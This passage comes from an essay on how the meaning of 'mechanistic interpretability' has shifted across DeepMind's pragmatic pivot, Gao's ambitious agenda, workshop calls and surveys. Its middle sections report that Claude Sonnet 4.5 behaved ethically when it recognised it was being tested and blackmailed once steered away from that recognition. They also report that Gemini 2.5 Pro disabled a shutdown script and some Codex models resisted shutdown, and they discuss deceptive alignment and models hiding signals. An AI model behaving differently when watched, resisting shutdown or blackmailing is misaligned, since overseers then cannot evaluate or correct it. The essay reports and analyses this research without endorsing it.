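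The DeepMind team learned more when it tested sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that track whether a model knows facts about a person or place. But when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, linear probes and steering vectors did better. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour.

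The team now starts with a goal for future models and looks for a "proxy task", an experiment on today's models that tests whether the research is getting closer to that goal. In one such task, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to find it. The team tries the simplest methods first and aims to review open-ended projects after two weeks.

These results are good evidence about sparse autoencoders but weaker evidence about reverse engineering in general, since an autoencoder only supplies candidate variables for an algorithm. The team itself wrote that ambitious reverse engineering should continue as one bet among several, and that the best argument for the new approach was its own promise.

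### Is it still mechanistic interpretability?

The team raised this question and answered no, because they were proposing something broader. They added that "semantics are unimportant here" and that they didn't much care whether they kept the name "Mechanistic Interpretability Team". They wanted people with these skills to work on the most important problems.

That answer compares the new programme with what the team called the "classic" conception of the field. In an appendix on terminology, they gave a different definition, which they credited to their colleague Arthur Conmy. "Mechanistic" means that the work is about a model's internals, its weights and activations. "Interpretability" means that it is about understanding or explaining the model's behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability is work that meets both conditions, which leaves three other kinds:

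| | To understand or explain behaviour | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Uses internals | Mechanistic interpretability, such as tracing the Mary and John circuit | "Model internals", such as running a probe to catch misuse |
| Does not use internals | Black-box interpretability, such as reading a model's chain of thought | Standard machine learning |

This definition requires neither an algorithm nor a causal mechanism. It is close to the broad technical sense that Saphra and Wiegreffe described, but adds a condition about purpose. The team made it broad deliberately, and described reverse engineering as "a more niche means to an end". They wanted to include work that many people in the community were already doing and that a narrower definition would exclude, such as research on sparse autoencoders, which they thought too inaccurate to count as reverse engineering.

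The definition also classifies some methods differently from Nanda's 2022 glossary, which put both probing and ROME, a method for editing facts in a model, outside the field. Probing now counts if researchers use it to explain a model's behaviour, but editing with ROME still doesn't, because it changes the model without explaining it. This classification is more consistent than the glossary's.

Even this definition was too narrow for the new programme. The team wrote that they had moved from "mechanistic AND interpretability" to "mechanistic OR interpretability", which covers every part of the table except standard machine learning.

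### How Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its tests

The team's main example came from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. According to Google DeepMind, the measured rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested, and in those cases it deliberately chose the most ethical action.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then changed the model's activations during the tests. As Nanda described it, they compared the activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" with those on a prompt like "you are talking to a real user". If these activations are *h*₁ and *h*₂, the difference *v* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ is a rough direction for "this is a test". Subtracting it replaces the model's activations *h* with

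*h* − *αv*

where the number *α* sets the strength. With the vector subtracted, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

The 8% is not a reliable estimate of the model's true rate. The vector might also have carried concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the blackmail. Nanda's team raised this possibility but thought it unlikely. They also reported that several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone, so the result depended on the choice of vector. Still, the experiment gave Anthropic a good reason not to trust the 0%.

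This is not reverse engineering, because the researchers recovered no algorithm. They did not learn how the model recognises a test or how that recognition changes its decisions. The project meets the first half of DeepMind's definition because it involves internals. On the second half, Nanda's team judged that the researchers had used internals mainly for control, and classified the project as "model internals but not interpretability". So by the team's own account, its main example is not mechanistic interpretability even in the broad sense, and belongs only to the wider programme.

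That verdict seems too strict. The 0% was puzzling, and the intervention supported the explanation that the model behaved well partly because it believed it was being tested. On that reading, the researchers used internals to explain behaviour, so the project meets both halves of the definition. The calculation is the same either way, so the classification depends on what one thinks the experiment was for.

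Another of the team's examples has the opposite problem. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it could finish them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read its chain of thought and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they clarified in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They had explained the behaviour without looking at any activations, which makes this black-box interpretability. The explanation may not apply to other models, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even after such a clarification.

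Nanda's team once believed that working with internals was inherently more rigorous, but concluded that it is not. That belief was part of the original case for studying mechanisms, so the team changed more than its terminology.

### A new name for the old aim

Once "mechanistic interpretability" could mean any use of a model's internals to explain its behaviour, people who still wanted to reverse engineer networks needed a more specific name. Nanda's team wrote of "ambitious reverse-engineering" and "ambitious mech interp". Four days after their post, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He called the field "ambitious mechanistic interpretability" (AMI) and defined its goal as "to fully understand how neural networks work". It is unclear who first used the phrase as a name.

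A name like this is a retronym, a new name for an old thing, needed once the original name is used for something else. People began saying "acoustic guitar" only after electric guitars appeared. The new name doesn't match the old meaning exactly, though. Wang and colleagues set out to explain one behaviour of GPT-2 small, which was enough to count as mechanistic interpretability in 2022. Full understanding of a network is a much larger goal, closer to the complete path from input to output that some researchers wanted to require.

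*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field's research agendas, gave the pragmatic approach its own entry. It contrasted the approach with "complete mechanistic reverse-engineering" and estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on it.

In 2026 a LessWrong post, *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?*, explained the change to newcomers who wanted to read work from before 2024. It quoted the papers on grokking and on Mary and John for the original meaning, reverse engineering, and DeepMind's definition for the current one. According to the post, people now called the original kind of work "ambitious mech interp" and used "mech interp" for what had been called "transparency techniques". The author thought the change was reasonable.

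The post also shows how the change in meaning can mislead readers. An older text might claim that mechanistic interpretability would let people detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. The writer may have meant that researchers would read the deception in the model's algorithm, but a reader who assumes the current meaning could think the claim is about a probe, which might fail in quite different ways.

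One reader asked whether people really used the term for things like linear probes that have nothing to do with mechanisms, and said that if so, it "seems perverse". This reader wanted "mechanistic interpretability" to mean studying the mechanisms by which a network computes something useful, as Olah's team had done with curve detectors. They would call looking for other useful information in weights and activations just "interpretability", and use "ambitious mechanistic interpretability" for understanding every step from input to output. Another reader confirmed that people did use the term that way, and linked to the posters from a 2026 workshop.

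The objector, who was not a researcher in the field, conceded that clear terminology matters more than terminology that makes intuitive sense. But DeepMind's usage isn't especially clear either, as the case of Sonnet 4.5 shows. The objector's terms would at least give the circuits research and the probes different names, but many researchers would have to stop using a label they already apply to their own work.

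The post also slightly oversimplifies the history. Wang and colleagues described the field loosely in their abstract and strictly in their introduction, so both meanings were already in use in 2022. Saphra and Wiegreffe had documented the broader use by 2024. DeepMind's definition gave a prominent team's backing to this existing use.

### Arguments that apply to only one sense

The shift makes it harder to tell what the field's critics are criticising. In May 2025, seven months before the pivot, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the field had produced almost nothing of value and deserved fewer resources. They took the field's aim to be reverse engineering AI systems by finding the neurons and circuits responsible for particular tasks.

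Hendrycks and Hiscott's main argument was that large networks are too complex to explain part by part, just as meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule. They doubted that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, to a paragraph. If someone could, the model probably wouldn't need to be so large. A short explanation would also tend to leave out unusual cases, where the risks often lie.

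This is a serious objection to complete reverse engineering, though Olah had warned against expecting short explanations. It hardly applies to the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, which needed only one direction in the activations and no explanation of the rest.

They listed several kinds of failure. The most relevant came from a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, researchers found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. This is good evidence that circuit analysis is laborious and incomplete in large models. But the list also included saliency maps, and Olah had coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from them. Saliency maps belong to the field only in the broad cultural sense of the term, so their failure isn't evidence about circuits.

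Instead, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a characteristic such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. The steering vector in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment is a similar tool. Under DeepMind's definition, representation engineering is mechanistic interpretability whenever researchers use it to explain what a model does, so the article supports the field in that sense while arguing against it in another.

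Even the article's first sentence differs between the AI Frontiers website and the newsletter. The website says that DeepMind researchers had deprioritised sparse autoencoders, while the newsletter says that DeepMind had deprioritised "its work on mechanistic interpretability". The website version is accurate. Someone who read only the newsletter could have concluded that DeepMind was leaving the field, when the team was setting aside one technique and continuing to work with models' internals.

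Hendrycks and Hiscott were responding partly to Dario Amodei, who had called for more mechanistic interpretability and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. They pointed out that an MRI scan shows which regions of the brain are active but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron. The MRI analogy fits representation engineering better than reverse engineering, so Amodei and his critics may have disagreed mainly about what to call the research.

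Defences of the field can have the same problem. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers the complaint that interpretability has led to no major innovations. One of its examples is a 2013 method for tracing an image classifier's decisions, which helped Zeiler and Fergus build a better classifier. Another is induction heads, which led to better versions of state space models, an alternative to transformers. Both examples support interpretability in general, but only induction heads came out of circuits research, so the 2013 method is weak evidence for funding reverse engineering.

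### The case for understanding networks completely

Gao gave two reasons to keep the older aim. First, a model's behaviour may not reveal which explanation of it is right, particularly if the model is hiding its intentions. He compared pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, whereas a debugger lets the programmer inspect the whole running program and quickly exposes assumptions they didn't know they were making. Second, future systems may differ greatly from current ones, and people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail.

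Nanda's team had complained that ambitious work lacked a good way to measure progress. Gao disagreed, arguing that researchers can replace everything outside a proposed circuit with average values and check whether the model still does the task. They can also replace activations with the values their explanation predicts. Gao admitted that all existing techniques scored zero on the strictest tests anyone had devised, but he took this to mean that the field had plenty of room to improve.

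As evidence of progress, Gao compared his group's results at OpenAI with the Mary and John circuit, which has 26 attention heads with 64 internal channels each, or 1,664 channels in all. His group could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Its test was also harder, because it used average values from the model's whole training text, whereas the earlier test had used averages from sentences in the task. Gao acknowledged that the comparison is not quite fair, because his group trained new models designed to be easier to interpret. He guessed that researchers could extend the method to existing models, and hoped for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, the predecessor of GPT-2.

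David Bau responded to the pivot with a slightly different defense, of research driven by curiosity, in a workshop talk that December, later published as Bau (2025), *In Defense of Curiosity*. He compared interpretability to glassmaking in Venice, where craftsmen around 1600 made lenses for spectacles. Galileo used such lenses to build a telescope, which impressed the Venetian senate because it showed distant ships. Then he pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had been trying to settle a long-standing question about the planets, and Bau revised the passage to make that clearer. The corrected story is a weaker argument for following curiosity wherever it leads, but still a good one for research with no immediate use.

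Bau argued for long-term science but did not claim that anyone must understand a whole network. One of his examples, the ROME study, examined how a model stores individual facts. Nanda's team had partly accepted his point in advance. They agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought too many already did. They also distinguished this kind of research from complete reverse engineering, and found it hard to say how much complete reverse engineering people do in practice.

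Other critics doubted that proxy tasks would lead to understanding at all. In the blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh told researchers to commit either to "understanding the machine" or to "moving the metric". Nanda's team partly answered this criticism by arguing that a proxy task can test understanding. If researchers claim that a single direction in the activations makes a model refuse harmful requests, they can predict that removing it will make the model comply, and check. But a correct prediction of this kind can come from very partial knowledge, which the team regarded as a strength of the approach.

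Some readers of Gao's post supported him because training a model against a signal of bad behaviour may teach it to hide the signal. One commenter expected this to limit what pragmatic methods can achieve, and thought deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause of the problem.

Another commenter doubted that the ambitious aim was coherent. They argued that a person cannot hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even one fully reliable answer about it would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. If the aim were only to get more reliable answers than other methods give, the commenter saw no reason to call the work "ambitious" instead of "pragmatic". Gao had conceded in the post that full understanding might be impossible and that nobody had a watertight definition of it.

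## How workshops and surveys use the term now

Workshop organisers and survey writers have to decide which of other people's papers belong, so their choices are better evidence of how the field uses the term than the definition from Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which could choose one that suited its own plans. Workshop organisers have loosened the definition with each new edition since 2024, while a major 2026 survey tightens it again.

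### From a panel to three workshops

The older community was the first to discuss the term's meaning in public. In 2023 BlackboxNLP held a panel discussion on mechanistic interpretability in Singapore, which Saphra and Wiegreffe cite as a case of experienced researchers asking what the term meant. The workshop's organisers, Belinkov, Hao and colleagues (2023), mentioned only "a panel discussion with experts in the field" in the proceedings, so the arguments are available only in the recording.

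The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) took place at ICML in Vienna that July. Its seven organisers defined the field as reverse engineering a network's algorithms into mechanisms that people can understand, but they also invited software, datasets, tutorials, negative results and any other paper with a convincing case that it advanced the field. A forum announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), invited work on model internals "even if it's not 'traditional' mech interp". The organisers accepted 93 papers, about twice as many as BlackboxNLP had the year before. They gave first prize to a paper on the geometry of concepts in language models, which, judging by its title, is about how models represent ideas rather than any algorithm they run.

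The organisers did exclude some methods, but not very consistently. They treated linear probing and fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) as baselines that mechanistic interpretability should beat in a "fair fight". They also called representation engineering a "non-mechanistic" baseline, citing the 2023 paper by Andy Zou and others that Belinkov had criticised for ignoring earlier work. Yet on the same page they credited "techniques from mechanistic interpretability" with controlling models' behaviour, and one of their two examples was a 2023 paper by Turner and colleagues on steering vectors. The methods in both papers change a model's behaviour by altering its activations along a chosen direction, so it is hard to see a technical reason for classifying them differently.

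The page cited sources for activation patching more carefully than earlier reference works did. The first paper it cites on the technique is the 2020 study by Vig and colleagues. Nanda, one of the organisers, had credited the technique to the ROME paper in his glossary.

The organisers of the second Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025), held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, dropped reverse engineering from their short definition. They asked for papers that "advance our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them", and promised to take "an expansive view". Four months later, DeepMind's team published nearly the same two conditions, that the work use a model's internals and that it aim at understanding. This is probably not a coincidence, since NeurIPS (2025) lists DeepMind's Nanda among the workshop's organisers. In the Mechanistic Interpretability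 Workshop's later *Reminder* (2025), the organisers welcomed any work that helps people understand models, under the heading "Expanded Scope".

*Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third edition of the workshop at ICML 2026, defines the field as "the study of how neural networks function". Taken literally, this would include much of ordinary machine learning theory and perhaps behavioural tests. The definition is only a clause in a pitch to a general conference, so it should not be given much weight. But the proposal also plans the programme around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches, which requires a name broad enough to cover both.

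A call for papers shows what organisers would accept but doesn't show what researchers submitted. Someone could check by counting how many accepted papers intervene on a model's internals and how many only describe them, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

Elsewhere, the term still has its stricter meaning. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as "reverse engineering approaches to understanding particular properties of neural models" and lists it separately from saliency and probing. ICML's *Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability for Language Models*, also from 2025, calls it a sub-field of interpretability that reverse engineers a network's computations. So by 2025 BlackboxNLP, the older community's workshop, was using a narrower definition than the newer community's own workshop. This is probably because a list of topics is useful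 only if the items differ, whereas a workshop named after the whole field benefits from being broad.

In *The First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, a funding appeal on the grants site Manifund, the organisers contrast mechanistic interpretability with the "post-hoc" methods of traditional explainable AI, which explain a model's decisions after the fact. Olah, who began in computer vision, originally drew a similar contrast with saliency maps. The organisers needed a separate workshop because most interpretability research had moved to language models.

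### Three surveys, 2024 and 2025

Surveys tend to give stricter definitions than workshops, and then to include work that does not meet them.

Bereska and Gavves gave one of the strictest definitions in April 2024, when they wrote in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that the field "aims to completely specify a neural network's computation", possibly in a form as explicit as pseudocode, which is what Filan had hoped for in 2018. They added that its strong motivation towards AI safety also sets the field apart. Motivation is awkward to include in a definition, because two researchers could run the same experiment on the same model and only the one worried about safety would be doing mechanistic interpretability. Many people in the field at the time did have that motivation.

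"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", from January 2025, uses a more unusual definition. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledged Saphra and Wiegreffe's point that people use the term inconsistently, and chose a "technical sense": research on the mechanisms behind a network's generalisation, its ability to handle a whole class of problems, including cases it has not seen. They distinguished mechanistic interpretability from two other strands of interpretability. One builds models simple enough to read, such as decision trees. The other explains why a model made a particular decision, and includes saliency maps.

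Researchers found that image classifiers sometimes recognise a fish by the fingers of the angler holding it. A saliency map might highlight the fingers in one photograph, which would explain that decision. It would not show whether the network relies on fingers to recognise fish in general, or which internal parts are involved, which are questions about generalisation.

This definition does not require recovering an algorithm. Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood if people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or for another practical purpose, such as controlling it. They recognise two ways to reach this understanding. Reverse engineering starts with a network's parts and tries to determine what each one does, while concept-based interpretability starts with a concept and looks for the parts that represent it. The second approach includes probes, even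 though the review explains that probes detect correlations and not causal variables. It also includes the paper by Zou and others, which the review lists among its examples of mechanistic work.

Four of the seven organisers of the 2024 workshop (Geva, Geiger, Nanda and Tegmark) also helped to write "Open Problems", so within six months an overlapping group had placed the same paper both outside the field and inside it. This does not mean that any of them changed their minds, because Apollo Research, the AI safety non-profit that led the project, combined the contributors' views on behalf of the research funder Schmidt Sciences, and a disclaimer warns that the result may not reflect the views of any one of them. The contributors also disagreed about the field itself. One of them, Stephen Casper, had accused it in 2023 of renaming other people's research. "Open Problems" appeared in a peer-reviewed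 journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, in September 2025.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, of Wrocław University of Science and Technology in Poland, wrote *Unboxing the Black Box* (November 2025) from the perspective of explainable AI, the broader effort to make AI decisions understandable. They wanted their definition, which requires readable algorithms, to connect mechanistic interpretability to other research on model internals while distinguishing it by its focus on computation.

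Their classification of methods is more permissive than the definition. It sorts research by the part of the network under study, by the task, and by whether researchers intervene or only observe. Observation includes looking at weights, activations or gradients, so causal testing is optional. They also concede that most current research addresses only parts of the goal of reverse engineering a network. Like the organisers of the 2024 workshop, they define the field by its ultimate aim and then admit anything that might contribute to it. This is reasonable for a young field, but the definition then excludes very little.

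### What the 2026 survey requires

"Understanding AI from the Inside" has 27 authors, led by Fazl Barez and Tung-Yu Wu at Oxford. Several, including Saphra, come from the older tradition. Hassan Sajjad co-wrote early probing studies of translation systems with Belinkov, and Yanai Elazar developed amnesic probing, which removes a piece of information from a model's activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Barez and Mor Geva had organised the 2024 workshop. Neither Olah nor Nanda took part, and only one author lists Anthropic as an affiliation.

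Barez and colleagues define their survey's scope by two criteria, engagement with internals and causal evidence from interventions. Later parts of the survey are looser. A formal definition in the chapter on basic concepts requires only that researchers study a model *f* by examining its activations and weights "in relation to its behaviour". The survey contrasts this with behavioural interpretability, which uses only pairs of inputs *x* and outputs *f*(*x*) from a finite set of tests. The formal definition does not mention interventions, so a probe that detects when a model is about to give a false answer would arguably qualify.

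They define a *mechanism* as the organisation of activations, of the units that represent information, or of the transformations applied to them "that together produce a particular model behaviour". The word "produce" reintroduces causation. A circuit is one way to describe a mechanism.

The survey distinguishes two kinds of circuit research. In one, researchers look for a minimal set of components that can reproduce a behaviour across a set of examples, as Wang and colleagues did with the Mary and John sentences. In the other, they trace how features interact to produce the output for a single prompt. This second kind fits awkwardly with "Open Problems", where Sharkey and colleagues assign the explanation of single decisions to a different strand of interpretability. Under their definition, it would count as mechanistic only if researchers also learned something about other prompts from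 the circuit.

Probes are the hardest method to classify. The survey discusses them separately from mechanistic methods, and a summary table describes concept-based methods, including probes, as "not mechanistic without causal intervention". But the discussion also calls probes one of the most widely used tools in mechanistic interpretability. Both can be true because researchers can use a tool that does not meet the standard by itself. Barez and colleagues give the example of a probe that detects deceptive reasoning. Researchers would still need interventions to check for a false alarm, and further analysis to learn why the model deceives.

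The same table lists sparse autoencoders as mechanistic, which is harder to justify. The survey warns that many of the features they extract "may be non-causal or illusory". It also defines a feature as something causally relevant to a concept, a standard that neither an untested sparse autoencoder nor an untested probe meets. Sparse autoencoders arguably supply the parts from which researchers build circuits, whereas a probe looks for a single property chosen in advance, but this difference is not one of the survey's two criteria. Sharkey and colleagues were more consistent, because they described sparse autoencoders and probes as two ways of searching for the same kind of direction and counted both as mechanistic.

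DeepMind's team classified Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a use of model internals but not as interpretability. By the survey's criteria, however, the experiment is mechanistic, because the researchers intervened on activations and showed an effect. The results below come from applying each definition to this experiment and to an untested probe. Some are inferences from what the documents say about similar methods.

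| Definition | Probe with no follow-up test | Steering Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2024 | Outside, a baseline | Unclear |
| Sharkey and colleagues, 2025 | Inside | Probably inside |
| *Unboxing the Black Box*, 2025 | Inside, as an observation | Probably inside, as an intervention |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Inside, if it helps explain behaviour | Outside, by the team's own verdict |
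| Barez and colleagues, 2026 | Outside | Inside |

DeepMind's definition and the survey's can give opposite results for the same study, because DeepMind's depends on the study's purpose and the survey's depends on the kind of evidence. The survey's definition is easier to apply, since readers can check whether researchers intervened but often have to guess what they were trying to do. Its drawback is that it admits interventions that work without anyone knowing why. Barez and colleagues recognise this, and write that changing a behaviour supports a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism behind it.

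The survey's criteria do not determine what it covers. It has a long chapter on tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, although it says this research meets neither criterion. It only briefly discusses causal abstraction, which has the most exact account of when a network implements an algorithm. The survey calls causal abstraction "arguably mechanistic" but says it needs a different theoretical framework.

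The criteria do not fit the survey's long history of the field either. By the survey's account, Jeffrey Elman's 1991 study observed a network's internal states without intervening on anything, so a paper like it would not count as mechanistic today. Neither would the work of researchers who inspected neurons by hand in the mid-2010s. A history can include forerunners that fall short of the current standard, as histories of chemistry include alchemists, but including them does not show that people were already doing what the survey now calls mechanistic interpretability.

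### Have the two communities merged?

The convergence that Barez and colleagues describe seems to conflict with Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's claim a year earlier that academia had not broadly adopted the word "mechanistic". Each claim could be true of a different group, and neither has strong evidence behind it.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched for the term in the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and found 23 works for 2024, compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". But the 2024 workshop alone accepted 93 papers, four times the number in the database. Those papers were non-archival, meaning that the workshop did not formally publish them, so a database would list only the ones that later appeared elsewhere. The search is decent evidence that the term had not spread far through explainable AI as a whole, but poor evidence about its use at the large machine learning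 conferences, where it already had its own workshop and, by 2025, a tutorial.

Barez and colleagues give no count or source for the convergence, but their author list and the workshops offer some support for it. Saphra spoke on the panel at the 2024 workshop, the same year she and Wiegreffe described the split. In 2025 Wiegreffe helped organise the NeurIPS workshop with Nanda and Geiger. BlackboxNLP's regular topic list that year included a topic it had debated in 2023.

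These are mostly the same few people, however, and organisers look for speakers who can bridge a divide. Their presence is therefore weak evidence of whether a typical student on either side now reads the other's papers. By 2024 such invitations had not drawn the newer researchers to the specialised NLP venues, and the separate workshops have continued. Citations would be better evidence. The 2024 workshop's page cites Vig and colleagues, which is an encouraging but very small example.

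The old division also survives in how researchers sort methods. The 2026 survey presents probes, attribution and concept-based approaches as methods from "the broader natural language processing (NLP) and representation learning communities", which may complement mechanistic analysis or substitute for it. That grouping is partly historical and doesn't match the survey's rule about interventions. For example, the 2018 study by Giulianelli and colleagues came from the NLP side but combined a probe with interventions, and would meet both criteria.
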